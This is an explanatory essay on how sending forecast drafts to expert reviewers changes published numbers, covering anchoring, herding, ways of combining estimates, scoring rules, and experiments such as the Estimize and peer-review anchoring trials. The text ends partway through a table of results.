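# How circulating drafts to expert reviewers changes published quantitative forecasts

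## What draft review is and how it can change a forecast

In draft review, forecasters show a forecast and its reasoning to selected people before publication and ask for their comments. Central banks do this with inflation projections, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with statements about future warming, and research organisations with estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence. The reviewers may be outside experts, colleagues, officials or the funder who commissioned the work. Some must also approve the text before it is published.

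Suppose an author estimates a 10% probability that a government will default on its debt within ten years. She sends a draft explaining her reasoning to eight reviewers, reads their comments and some months later publishes 6%. The 10% is the draft number, the estimate a forecaster held or circulated before review, and the 6% is the published number. Most readers will see only the published number. Someone who also has the draft can see that the estimate fell by four percentage points, but not why it fell or whether the reviewers influenced the change.

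### The missing counterfactual

The effect of review is the difference between the number the author published and the number she would have published without review, which nobody observes. She might have changed her estimate anyway. In the months between draft and publication, the government may have adopted an austerity budget, or she may have reread her own argument and found it less convincing. If she would have published 7% without review, then review lowered her published estimate of 6% by one point. If she would have published 4%, review raised it by two points, even though the published estimate is lower than the one in the draft.

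This is an instance of what Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The effect of a cause on a single case is the difference between the outcome with the cause and the outcome without it, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. One way around the problem is to assume stability, as a scientist does in expecting a piece of laboratory equipment measured last week to give the same reading today. Crediting the reviewers with the whole fall from 10% to 6% likewise assumes that the author's forecast would have stayed at 10% without them. Holland regarded such assumptions as untestable even for equipment, and an author's view of a hard question is much less stable over several months of thought than equipment is.

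The other way is to compare averages across many drafts. An investigator could randomly choose which drafts to send out for review, then compare the published numbers from the reviewed and unreviewed drafts. The difference would estimate the average effect of review, but it wouldn't explain this particular 6%.

### Reasons the number might move

Suppose the review did lower the estimate, from 10% to 6%. The most welcome explanation is that a reviewer had new information. For example, the reviewer may know that the government refinanced most of its foreign debt last year on easy terms, while the author did not. Economists call information that only one forecaster has private information, and draft review can bring it into the estimate. The evidence doesn't have to be strong to justify this change. The odds against default rise from 9 to 1 to nearly 16 to 1, so the news only has to be about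 1.7 times as likely if the government will keep paying as if it will default. How far a reviewer's opinion should move the author depends on how accurate that reviewer is and how much their evidence overlaps with the author's.

A reviewer can also correct an error without knowing anything the author does not. Suppose the author reached 10% by multiplying 0.5 for a recession, 0.4 for a banking crisis given the recession, and 0.5 for default given both. A careful reviewer with no opinion about the government's finances could notice that the historical cases in the author's appendix support 0.3 for the last step, which lowers the forecast to 6%.

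Anchoring means judging too close to a number one has already seen, regardless of its value as evidence. In draft review, the most likely anchor is the draft number. Reviewers who would have said 2% without seeing the draft may suggest 5% after reading "10%" on its first page, and the author may stay too close to her own 10% for the same reason. Anchoring on the draft therefore tends to make the change too small, so an estimate that hardly moves in review has not necessarily withstood scrutiny. A reviewer who suggests 4% gives the author a second anchor, which pulls her estimate down.

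A reviewer's comment can work as an anchor or as evidence, depending partly on what the reviewer includes. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), which describes a panel of AI agents that forecast together, argues that a bare estimate reduces everything an agent knows to one figure. The other agents cannot tell from it which documents lie behind a disagreement, so in practice it acts as "a social anchor rather than as evidence". The system's designers let the agents share arguments and source documents but no probabilities. This goes a little too far for human reviewers, because a bare 4% from someone with a long record of good forecasts is evidence, even though the author cannot inspect its basis.

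Herding means reporting a forecast closer to others' forecasts than one's own information warrants. An author who lowers a forecast from 10% to 6% because eight well-informed people think 10% is too high is not herding if their agreement justifies the move. She is herding if, after weighing everything, she believes 8% but publishes 6% to avoid standing apart. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) measure this bias as the forecast minus the best estimate its author could make from all her public and private information. In their model, a forecaster who wants to look well informed shades toward the consensus forecast, which is the average of the group's forecasts. One who hopes to win attention as the single most accurate forecaster instead anti-herds, reporting a forecast further from others' forecasts than her information warrants. For example,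 she might believe 8% but publish 12% to get noticed.

Anchoring and herding can lead to the same published number, but only the anchored author believes it. If both publish 6%, the anchored author would bet at 6%, while the herding author would still bet at 8%.

Concern for reputation can also keep experts from revising a forecast. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2025) models two experts who each report twice on a yes-or-no question, with new evidence arriving between reports. Their pay depends on how able their record makes them look. An expert whose new evidence contradicts her first report therefore considers both which answer is now more likely and how changing her mind will look. She can earn a reputation for sound judgement by standing by a first answer that proves right. If she learns that her colleague's first report agreed with hers, she expects to be proved right,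 which can be enough to make her repeat her first answer despite the new evidence. The argument is purely theoretical, but it suggests that approving reviewers can distort a forecast as well as critical ones.

Audience anchoring is shading a forecast toward what its expected readers believe or will accept. It differs from herding, in which forecasters are drawn toward other forecasters' numbers. For example, two of the eight reviewers might work at a finance ministry, and the author might gather from their remarks that nobody there will take a report with 10% in it seriously. Marinovic and colleagues study a closely related case, in which the audience rewards forecasters for a slant. Their examples include managers who forecast their own firm's earnings and politicians in office who benefit from a rosy view of the economy. In their model, forecasters who care about reputation or about winning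 make individual errors that cancel out on average, whereas an audience that rewards a slant pushes the average forecast to one side.

When several people must sign the same text, they may bargain over its wording. Two co-authors who believe 2% and 10% may settle on 6%, which neither of them believes. If they use words instead of numbers, they can agree on a phrase while still disagreeing about the probability. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls an American intelligence estimate of March 1951 that called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A staff office drafted it, about twenty experts went over it, and an interagency committee approved it. Kent himself had in mind odds of about 65:35 in favour of an attack. His colleagues on the board that had presided over the text had all agreed to the phrase, but when he asked them for their odds, the answers ranged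 from 20:80 to 80:20.

### One draft, two panels

These causes usually occur together, and a thought experiment helps to separate them. Suppose the same draft, with its 10% forecast, could go to either of two panels of eight reviewers. One panel consists of bankers who deal with the government in question and think default is a remote possibility. The other consists of historians of debt crises, who know of many governments that looked safe and then stopped paying. The author publishes 6% after the bankers' comments, or 14% after the historians' comments. The government is the same in both cases, so the eight-point difference comes from her choice of reviewers, even though she didn't mean that choice to affect her result.

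Bankers and historians know different things, so both panels may have passed on true information without distorting the estimate. Showing the author both sets of comments would test this. If information alone moved her, she should arrive at the same number whichever panel she heard from first. If she stays near 6% in one world and near 14% in the other, something besides the information is affecting her estimate.

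The other causes have different effects on the two published numbers. Any competent panel should catch an arithmetical mistake, so correcting one shifts both numbers in the same direction. Anchoring on the draft narrows the gap between them, because the author and both panels start from the same 10%. Herding and audience anchoring widen it, because the author yields to different people in each world. A small gap may therefore hide a good deal of influence, since these effects can offset each other. Asking the author in confidence what odds she would accept on a bet would also help separate a change in what she believes from a change in what she is willing to print.

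### How to score points, ranges and probabilities

A point forecast is a single value, such as 3% inflation next year. If inflation comes out at 3.6%, the error is 0.6 percentage points, and analysts usually average the sizes or the squares of such errors over many forecasts. A range forecast gives an interval and, if the forecaster is careful, the probability that the outcome will fall inside it, such as an 80% range from 2% to 4%. Inflation of 3.6% falls inside that range, but one result is too little to show whether the 80% was right. About eight in ten such ranges should contain the outcome, and among ranges that meet this standard, narrower ones are more useful. Reviewers who urge caution may lead an author to widen a range without moving its middle, and a comparison of point forecasts would miss that change.

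The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. *Proper Scoring Rules*, a guide to evaluating forecasts in energy markets, gives it for a yes-or-no event as (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the government never defaults, the 10% in the draft scores 0.01 and the published 6% scores 0.0036. If it does default, the scores are 0.81 and 0.8836, so the draft does better. A single outcome therefore favours whichever forecast was closer to it. If the true chance is 6%, always forecasting 10% would average 0.0580 over many such cases and always forecasting 6% would average 0.0564. It would take some 560 independent cases for that difference to reach twice its standard error. For a one-off report on a rare event, the outcome will hardly ever show whether review helped.

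Accuracy is how close forecasts are to outcomes, and calibration is narrower. In Marinovic and colleagues' example, a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on x% of the days for which she gave a probability of x%. They call this a minimal requirement because a forecaster can meet it by giving the long-run frequency every day. If it rains on 30 days in 100, someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Suppose another forecaster says 10% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 5 of them, and says 50% on the other 50, and it rains on 25. She is just as well calibrated but has a better score, 0.17. Review that moves every estimate toward the same safe figure could therefore preserve calibration but lose information.

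### Kinds of evidence

The best evidence is a direct comparison of the draft and published numbers for the same forecast. It shows how far the number moved during the process being studied, though rarely why. In late 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the British budget, took the exceptional step of releasing the early rounds of its autumn forecast. Press reports had suggested that its figures were swinging wildly and that it had given way to pressure. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Tom Josephs of the OBR describes how the tax authority supplies a first forecast, OBR staff respond with questions and challenges, and the two sides agree changes for the next round. His colleague David Miles adds that a jump in oil prices or a new tariff would also move the figures. A change between rounds may therefore combine the effects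 of challenges, corrections and outside news. Dates can sometimes help rule out a cause. Miles testified that the OBR had chosen in July the window of days from which it would take market interest rates, which counts against the suspicion that somebody shifted it at the last minute to help the government.

Experiments vary what people see and keep everything else the same, so they can establish a cause, though usually in a setting some way from draft review. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked with Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings and could normally see one another's forecasts first. For randomly chosen users and stocks, the researchers hid the other forecasts, collected a blind forecast, then immediately restored the view and let the user revise. The blind forecast is close to a record of what the same person would have said alone, which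 the debt author's case lacks. Liu, Jecmen and Conitzer (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, used a control group instead. They designed a trial with 108 researchers in which one group's revised scores should match the other group's scores if there was no anchoring, and they found no significant evidence of anchoring.

Indirect evidence, in which the investigator has only published forecasts and infers influence from their pattern, ranks last. Guedj and Bouchaud (2005), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, found that equity analysts' forecasts were much closer to one another than to the earnings companies later reported, by a factor of about ten for large American firms, and concluded that the analysts must be copying. Marinovic and colleagues object that analysts who never copy will produce the same pattern if their private information is weak, since each then stays close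 to what everybody already knew. By their formulas, analysts would produce a factor of ten without herding if private information deserved about 1% of the weight in each forecast. That share may well be too small for professional analysts, but the closeness of the forecasts cannot show whether they copied.

Most research on herding is indirect in this sense, and it also studies people in a different situation from draft review. Economists and equity analysts see one another's published numbers, not drafts. An analyst has no obligation to a rival and can privately ignore the rival's forecast. A forecaster whose draft is under review receives objections addressed to her, often with reasons, from people she may know and who sometimes control her funding or the release of the text. She may learn more from these objections than an analyst learns from a rival's number, but she may also find them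 harder to reject.

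## When a forecaster should move toward reviewers' estimates

When a reviewer's estimate differs from the author's, the author usually has reason to move toward it, and under simple assumptions can calculate how far. Suppose a draft dates the first commercial fusion power plant to 2040, and a reviewer who has not seen that date says 2050. Suppose also that neither tends to guess too early or too late, and that each person's errors have a standard deviation of 10 years. If those errors follow a bell curve, each estimate falls within 10 years of the true date about two times in three.

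### Combining two dates

Take first the case in which the two people's errors are independent, so that learning that the author had guessed too early would give no hint about the reviewer. The best combined estimate then weights each date by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. If the author's errors have standard deviation s and the reviewer's have standard deviation r, the author should move this share of the distance toward the reviewer:

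w = s² / (s² + r²)

Da and Huang use the same formula as their benchmark for how an analyst should combine her own information with the consensus forecast. In the fusion example, both standard deviations are 10 years, so w is one half and the author should publish 2045. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 10/√2, or about 7.1 years, so the author is also more certain than before.

Real authors and reviewers often read the same papers and make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the formula becomes:

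w = (s² − ρsr) / (s² + r² − 2ρsr)

The variance of the combined estimate is s²r²(1 − ρ²) divided by the same denominator. With equal standard deviations, w is still one half whatever the correlation, so the author should again publish 2045. But at a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the result is about 9.5 years, only slightly below the 10 she started with, so she learns much less than before.

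When one of the two is less accurate, the correlation between their errors also affects how far the author should move. If the reviewer's standard deviation is 15 years and the errors are independent, the author should move 31% of the way, to 2043. If the correlation is 0.8, the formula gives a weight of minus 24%, and the best estimate is 2038, further from the reviewer's than the draft was. The reviewer's errors are then mostly larger versions of the errors the two share, so a later estimate from the reviewer is a sign that both are too late. Few authors know the correlation well enough to act on a negative weight, but they can give little or no weight to a reviewer who relies on the same material and handles it less well.

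Many reviewers can add little more information than one if their errors are correlated. Suppose an author forecasts 2040 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and eight equally accurate reviewers give dates that average 2050. If all nine people's errors are independent, the author should give her own date one ninth of the weight and publish 2049, with a standard deviation of 3.3 years. Now suppose the eight reviewers trained in the same laboratories, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another but none with the author's. Their average then deserves only 55% of the weight, which gives a date between 2045 and 2046, close to the 2045 that a single reviewer would have justified.

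The formulas make two further assumptions. The first is that the reviewer formed her date before she read the draft. If she privately thought 2060, read the author's 2040 and wrote down the midpoint, her 2050 already takes the draft into account. The author should then adopt 2050, because averaging again would give 2045, five years too early. The second assumption is that the standard deviations are known, so the combined standard deviation is 7.1 years whether the two dates are ten years apart or sixty. If the reviewer says 2100, the 60-year gap is more than four times the standard deviation that independent errors would give it. The author should then suspect that someone is overconfident or that the two of them have read the question differently, and averaging to 2070 would be a poor response to either problem.

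### Combining two probabilities

The average of two probabilities depends on the scale used. If an author says 5% and an equally good reviewer says 40%, the direct average is 22.5%. The alternative is to average their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't. The author's odds are 1 to 19 and the reviewer's are 2 to 3, so their log-odds are −2.94 and −0.41. These average −1.67, which corresponds to a probability of about 16%.

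If an author thinks either she or the reviewer has the right analysis but can't tell which, she should take the direct average, because her probability is then half of 5% plus half of 40%. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both are making noisy estimates from the same evidence, with errors about as large in either direction on the log-odds scale. The relative gap between the methods grows as the probabilities shrink. For estimates of 0.1% and 10%, the direct average is about 5% and the log-odds average about 1%, so the choice of method alone can change a risk estimate fivefold.

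Neither average is right when the two people have separate evidence. Suppose both started from a base rate of 2%, and the author's evidence raised her estimate to 5% while different evidence raised the reviewer's to 40%. Both pieces of evidence raise the probability, so the author should count both. Multiplying the two sets of odds and dividing by the odds at the base rate gives about 63%, higher than either estimate. If they had reached the same estimates from a base rate of 10%, the calculation would give 24%, because the author's evidence would have lowered the probability. An author therefore needs to know how a reviewer arrived at an estimate before she can tell whether her revised forecast should be above or below it.

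### How far people move in experiments

Psychologists have measured how far people do move, mostly in a design called the judge-advisor system. A participant estimates some quantity, such as the rent of a flat, then sees another person's estimate and may revise. The weight on advice is the share of the distance moved:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. These experiments record each participant's estimate before and after the advice, as direct evidence must, but the participants are not authors revising a report, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about draft review.

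*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 data sets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. Only this description independently predicted the overall weight, and participants' age, gender and culture made no difference. Bailey and colleagues take 50% as the rational benchmark, which is the weight the formula gives for one equally accurate advisor with independent errors. By that standard, people give their own estimates too much weight. Moving 37% of the way toward a neutral reviewer's estimate would put the fusion author's forecast at about 2043 or 2044.

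Bednarik and Schultze (2015) note in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* that earlier work compared averaging with choosing the better of two estimates and neglected unequal weighting, which people often use. The formulas show that unequal weighting can be nearly as accurate as averaging. An author who moves 37% of the way toward one equally good, independent reviewer ends with a standard deviation of 7.3 years, against 7.1 for an even split. But if she moves 37% of the way toward the average of eight such reviewers, she ends with 6.4 years, when the best weighting would give 3.3. Giving reviewers too little weight therefore does much more harm with a well-chosen panel than with a single reviewer.

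An author often doesn't know what information a reviewer's number is based on. *Did You See What I Saw?* (Kwasnica, Velthuis and Williams, 2019) reproduced that uncertainty in an experiment on forecasting a hypothetical firm's earnings. Each subject chose one of two information sources and made a forecast, then saw the forecast of another randomly chosen subject, who might have used either source, and revised. Subjects generally moved too little toward the other forecast. Much of the shortfall came from a tendency to underestimate how closely other people's forecasts reflect their information. But when the less sophisticated subjects learned only that the other person had seen good news about the firm, rather than seeing that person's forecast, they moved too far, even though both messages carried the same information in this experiment. By analogy, a reviewer who writes "this looks much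 too low" might move some authors further than one who writes "I would say 40%".

### Experts who learn what their colleagues think

Professional forecasters might be less susceptible than the subjects of such experiments, or might have better reasons to listen. *Peer Effects in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Dräger, Gründler and Potrafke, 2025) reports an experiment with economic experts in 135 countries, whom the ifo Institute in Munich surveys every quarter. It took place in May and June 2022, as inflation surged. In a first wave, 615 experts answered questions about inflation and economic policy. Their average inflation forecasts by region ranged from about 3% in Eastern Asia to more than 30% in Western Asia and Eastern Africa. In a second wave of 1,206 experts, one randomly chosen group saw the average forecast for their region before giving their own. A second group saw the share of regional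 colleagues who ranked low inflation as the top economic priority. Two control groups saw the worldwide versions of those figures, and another saw nothing.

Among experts who saw the regional average, an average one percentage point higher went with a forecast about 0.17 points higher. This 0.17 is not a weight on advice, because the researchers did not collect a forecast before showing the information. They feared that asking twice would make experts answer to please them. Their regression also includes the regional average only for the group that saw it. Experts in Eastern Africa would have forecast higher inflation than experts in Eastern Asia even without seeing the average, so the 0.17 may partly reflect that difference rather than the effect of the information. The researchers control for each expert's view of conditions in their own country, but this probably removes only part of the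 problem.

Comparing the groups' errors avoids this weakness. The average error was 39.3% in the control group and 27.3% among experts who had seen their colleagues' forecasts. But Dräger and colleagues divided each error by the expert's own forecast, which penalises low forecasts. If inflation is 8%, a forecast of 4% has an error of 100% and a forecast of 16% has an error of 50%. The group that saw colleagues' priorities but no forecasts had the smallest average error, 22.8%, so copying a good number cannot be the whole explanation. Three months later, the estimated effect of seeing the forecasts was about 40% of its original size, though the estimate was imprecise. The researchers take this to mean that experts had learned something, since they expect mere anchoring to fade quickly.

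Some experts were shown what share of their colleagues considered inflation the top priority. When that share was ten percentage points higher, they forecast about 0.3 points more inflation, even though nobody had shown them a forecast. They were also more likely to recommend that the central bank act immediately, whereas seeing colleagues' numerical forecasts did not affect recommendations in this way. A reviewer's general alarm or calm can therefore influence a forecaster even if the reviewer gives no number.

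A further test with professionals is under way at ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim. Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, ask financial market experts to forecast quarterly German growth, and tell a randomly selected group what share of forecasters previously gave a lower figure than theirs. Their October 2025 description invites other researchers to predict the outcome and reports no results. The direction of any revisions will be hard to interpret alone, because a forecaster who learns that 90% of her colleagues were lower could come down either because she takes this as evidence or because she has strategic reasons not to stand out.

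Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf (2009), in *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, found that forecasters used the consensus they expected in their own forecasts, even though they had no incentive to herd. Younger forecasters and portfolio managers did so most. The researchers conclude that the forecasters were most likely thinking about what others believe. That makes sense for share prices, which depend partly on what other investors expect. The date of a fusion plant depends much less on what reviewers think, so their agreement matters only as evidence of what they know.

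### Low scores move people more than high ones

An author who revises only because of new information should respond equally to equally strong evidence in either direction. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested whether expert evaluators do this in two real grant competitions at an American medical school. They recruited 369 evaluators for 97 proposals competing for more than $250,000 in awards. Each evaluator scored a proposal alone, saw a range of scores attributed to other, anonymous reviewers, and could then revise the original score. The researchers had invented the reviewers' scores and varied them at random, so proposal quality could not explain differences in how evaluators reacted.

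Compared with evaluators who saw scores close to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. The scales ran to 8 in one competition and 9 in the other. These figures overstate the asymmetry because evaluators who began near the top or bottom of the scale had little room to see scores more extreme than their own. Among evaluators who began in the middle, the cut was 0.63 and the rise 0.56. Adjusting for the original score changes these to 0.66 and 0.50, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. Lower scores probably do move evaluators more than higher ones, but the difference is modest for those whose first score was in the middle.

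The evaluators' written explanations in the second competition suggest a mechanism. After evaluators saw lower scores from others, 85% of their comments discussed the merits of the proposal, compared with 74% after they saw higher scores. Those who saw lower scores went back and looked for faults, while those who saw higher scores more often wrote that they were confident in their first judgement. Evaluators can see either reaction as conscientious.

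The experiment supports the idea that authors search harder for errors after criticism than after praise, but it is less clear which way this would push a forecast. In grant review, a low score is plainly the critical one. When an author predicts that a new technology will work by 2030, the critical reviewer is the one with the lower probability. When an author predicts a disaster, the critical reviewer may be either the one who finds the forecast alarmist or the one who finds it complacent, so the experiment does not establish that risk estimates fall in review.

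### Better forecasters, worse consensus

The Estimize study by Da and Huang shows how an average forecast changes when forecasters see one another's estimates. Before running their experiments, they analysed 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 quarterly earnings announcements, made from March 2012 to March 2015. About a third of the 2,516 users were financial professionals, and the rest included students and people working in other industries. The website's records showed whether a user had viewed the page with everyone's forecasts for more than five seconds before submitting her own. On a typical announcement, users had done so for 36% of forecasts.

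Da and Huang first estimated how heavily users relied on private information. A forecaster who gives her own information too much weight tends to be too high when she is above the consensus and too low when she is below it. Da and Huang measured this by regressing each forecast's error on its distance from the consensus, where a slope of zero means the weighting is efficient. The slope was 0.42 for users who had not looked at others' estimates and 0.15 for those who had. By Da and Huang's formula, the first group gave their own information about 1.7 times the efficient weight and the second about 1.2 times. Looking therefore brought users closer to the efficient weight. It also improved their forecasts, which were about 0.7 cents a share closer to actual earnings than those of users who had not looked, for the same announcement.

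Da and Huang estimate, however, that the consensus on an announcement where every user had looked at others' estimates would be 3.8 cents less accurate than on one where nobody had. The median error was three cents. They also compared the average of the forecasts made after looking with the average of those made without looking for each announcement, and the average made without looking was closer in 59% of cases.

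Both results can hold because the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is their average squared distance from that average. Suppose a company will earn 100 cents a share, and two analysts working alone forecast 90 and 114. Their average squared error is 148 and their diversity is 144, so the squared error of their average, 102, is 4. If the second analyst sees the 90 and moves halfway, to 102, her forecast improves greatly and the average squared error falls to 52. But diversity falls to 36, so the average becomes 96 and its squared error rises to 16. The average gets worse because the first analyst's original error now has three times the weight of the second's.

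Users chose whether to look, however, and perhaps those with little information of their own looked most. The blind-forecast experiments, run in the second and third quarters of 2015, removed that choice, although everyone could still see the Wall Street consensus. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the nearest one by an unrestricted user within 24 hours, which gave them 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs each. The two groups had similar past accuracy and the same share of professionals, 27%. Individual unrestricted forecasts were more accurate by about 0.2 cents, but the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the outcome on 62 of the announcements. If the two averages were equally good, the blind average would win at least 62 times in about 2% of such experiments. Da and Huang report a probability below 0.0001, which a simple count of wins does not support.

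In their pilot, which covered 13 companies, Da and Huang compared users' blind forecasts with the same users' revisions, the closest thing in the study to a draft and a published number. In a regression on 104 forecasts, users had closed 53% of the gap between their blind forecast and the consensus, more than participants in most advice experiments. Individual forecasts improved for most companies. However, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revisions for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Its advantage on those ten was at most about 1.3 cents, and it was offset by a disadvantage of nearly three cents on Gilead, a drug company. Added over all 13 companies, the errors of each average came to $2.98 a share, so the pilot does not show that the blind average was closer by an amount that matters.

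From November 2015, Estimize hid other users' forecasts until a user had submitted their own. Over the next year, its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's in 64% of comparisons, up from 57% for the same companies before the change. The improvement was smaller where more than 30 people had submitted forecasts. Wall Street was the only control group, so other changes at Estimize could have contributed, but the improvement is consistent with the randomised results.

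### Whether an author who moves is simply learning

A large move toward reviewers' estimates is not in itself a sign of error, because the author may have learned something from them, as a forecaster should. For a single report, most of the evidence here supports this view. Participants in advice experiments and subjects in the earnings experiment moved less than the benchmark. Da and Huang call any weight on other people's forecasts herding, but the average Estimize user still gave their own information slightly too much weight after seeing others' forecasts, and seeing them made users more accurate. An author can still go wrong by treating eight like-minded reviewers as eight independent sources of evidence, or by searching harder for errors after criticism than after praise.

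The reply is weaker when readers average many reports. Suppose ten authors independently estimate the date of the first fusion plant and send their drafts to the same panel. Each author's estimate has a standard deviation of 10 years, as does the panel's joint view, which is independent of the authors' estimates. Each author follows the formula and moves halfway toward the panel's view.

| | Standard deviation of each report | Standard deviation of the ten-report average |
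|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 years | 3.2 years |
| One panel reviews all ten drafts | 7.1 years | 5.2 years |
| A separate panel reviews each draft | 7.1 years | 2.2 years |

When one panel reviews all ten reports, each report gets better but their average gets much worse, because the reports now share the panel's error and averaging doesn't cancel it. This happens without any author herding or making a mistake. The published dates are also closer together than the draft dates, so a reader who takes agreement as a sign of reliability will become more confident even though the average is less accurate.

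The harm depends on the quality of the panel. With ten reports, a shared panel improves the average only if the error in its joint view has a standard deviation below about 3.5 years. Eight reviewers as accurate as the authors would just reach that figure if their errors were independent, but eight who share sources would have a standard deviation well above it. Separate panels avoid the problem if their errors are independent of one another, because each adds new information to the field.

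Earlier reports can do the same damage as a shared panel. Suppose ten authors publish one after another, and each combines her own evidence perfectly with the report before hers. The tenth report then weights everyone's evidence equally and has a standard deviation of 3.2 years. But the average of the ten reports has a standard deviation of 4.1 years, because it gives the first author's evidence 29% of the weight and the tenth author's 1%. A reader who knew that the authors had worked this way would do better to use the last report alone. Da and Huang point out in an early draft of their paper that anyone who knows how much weight each forecaster gave to the others can recover the forecasters' private estimates and average those instead. With a shared panel, readers could do this easily if each author published her draft number beside the final one.

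## Anchoring on the number already in the draft

Readers can infer a panel's own view from published forecasts only if the drafts did not influence that view. A reviewer who reads "20%" on the first page, before she has thought about the question, may be influenced by it. Suppose she would have said 4% unaided but says 10% after reading the draft. She has moved 6 of the 16 percentage points toward the draft's figure, which gives it a weight of about 38%. The figure probably deserves some weight as evidence, since the author may have studied the question for a year. If it deserves 15%, the other 23 percentage points of weight are anchoring. Anchoring is therefore the part of the move that the evidence doesn't justify, so even a small move toward a worthless number counts, while a large move toward a well-argued draft may not.

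### Two copies of one report

An investigator can measure anchoring by giving groups of reviewers drafts that differ only in the forecast. Suppose she randomly splits a hundred engineers into two groups and gives them a report on the chance that a large dam will fail within fifty years. One group's copy puts the probability at 5% and the other's at 20%. She then asks each engineer for an estimate. If the first group averages 7% and the second 13%, the 6-point gap between the averages is 40% of the 15-point gap between the printed figures.

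Both groups read the same argument, so respect for the argument cannot explain the gap between their estimates. Respect for the author's judgement might, since an engineer could reasonably suppose that the author knows more about the dam than she wrote down. The investigator can rule out that explanation by telling both groups that a coin toss decided which figure went into their copy. The engineers then have no reason to treat the figure as evidence, and any remaining gap is anchoring. The same is true without the announcement if the report contains everything the author knows and the engineers realise it. Giving a third group a copy without the figure would show what engineers think without it, although the way a report divides up its question can also steer reviewers.

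The author can also anchor on the draft's number. She wrote the argument for 20% and sent it to people whose opinion matters to her, so she has reasons to defend it that no reviewer has. Her anchoring adds to theirs. Suppose the reviewers would have said 4% unaided, but the draft pulls them to about 10%. If the author moves 37% of the way toward them, as participants in advice experiments did with a neutral advisor, she publishes 16%. If they had told her 4%, she would have published 14%. She may also take eight comments near 10% for agreement among eight people, when the comments are similar partly because all eight read her draft.

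### Arbitrary numbers

In the classic anchoring experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number that was plainly irrelevant to the question that followed. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. The 55-point difference on the wheel moved the median estimate by 20 points, a weight of 36%.

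Many later experiments have also found anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after a correction for extensive publication bias. It shrinks or disappears when people see a number without comparing their answer with it. Reviewers of a forecast do make that comparison, because the author asks them whether the figure is too high or too low. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found stronger anchoring when participants had a second task to think about and when the anchor was more extreme.

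Experts judging work in their own field seem to anchor much less. Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, asked 12,041 scientists to rate, from 1 to 100, the quality of a paper they had once cited. Some first had to say whether the quality was above or below their questionnaire access code, a random number from 1 to 99. A code ten points higher raised the rating by about one point, a weight of 10%. The weight was 7% when the invitation had disclosed that the code would serve as an anchor. In an earlier survey, where scientists only had to type in the code, it had no effect. Only 2.84% of those invited answered, but random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair.

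Other groups in the survey saw the paper's true citation count instead of a code, and Bornmann and Ganser found no significant effect of it on ratings. The estimates are too imprecise to show that a meaningless number influenced scientists' ratings and a relevant one did not, which would be surprising. When the invitation had not disclosed the purpose of the citation count, the estimated weight was 3.5%, with a margin of error that reaches nearly 8%.

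Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens, and the explanations have different consequences for draft review. People may start from the number and stop adjusting too soon. They may also recall mainly the information that fits it, so that an engineer who reads 20% thinks of dams that failed and one who reads 5% thinks of dams that stood. In that case the draft number affects reviewers' arguments as well as their estimates, and an author who reads only the comments does not avoid its influence. Or the number may change how people use the scale without changing their opinion. This is plausible for a quality rating, which has no natural unit, but less so for a probability, which a person can check against the odds she would accept on a bet. Some of the effect in the survey may therefore not carry over to forecasts.

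### Trials in peer review

Scientific peer review is a closer parallel to an author who already has a number. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then change the score, but they rarely do. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers changed about one score in ten after the replies. Authors often complain that reviewers cling to their first impressions.

Liu and colleagues tested that complaint in a trial. They wrote a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. The control group saw the animation, which showed an improvement of 0.4 on a five-point scale. The other group saw only its first frame, which showed an improvement of 0.02. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended that the graph had failed to load, had them refresh the page and invited them to revise. Because the fault seemed technical, the reviewers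 had no reason to mark the paper down for its authors' carelessness.

| Average score | Before the correction | After the correction | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

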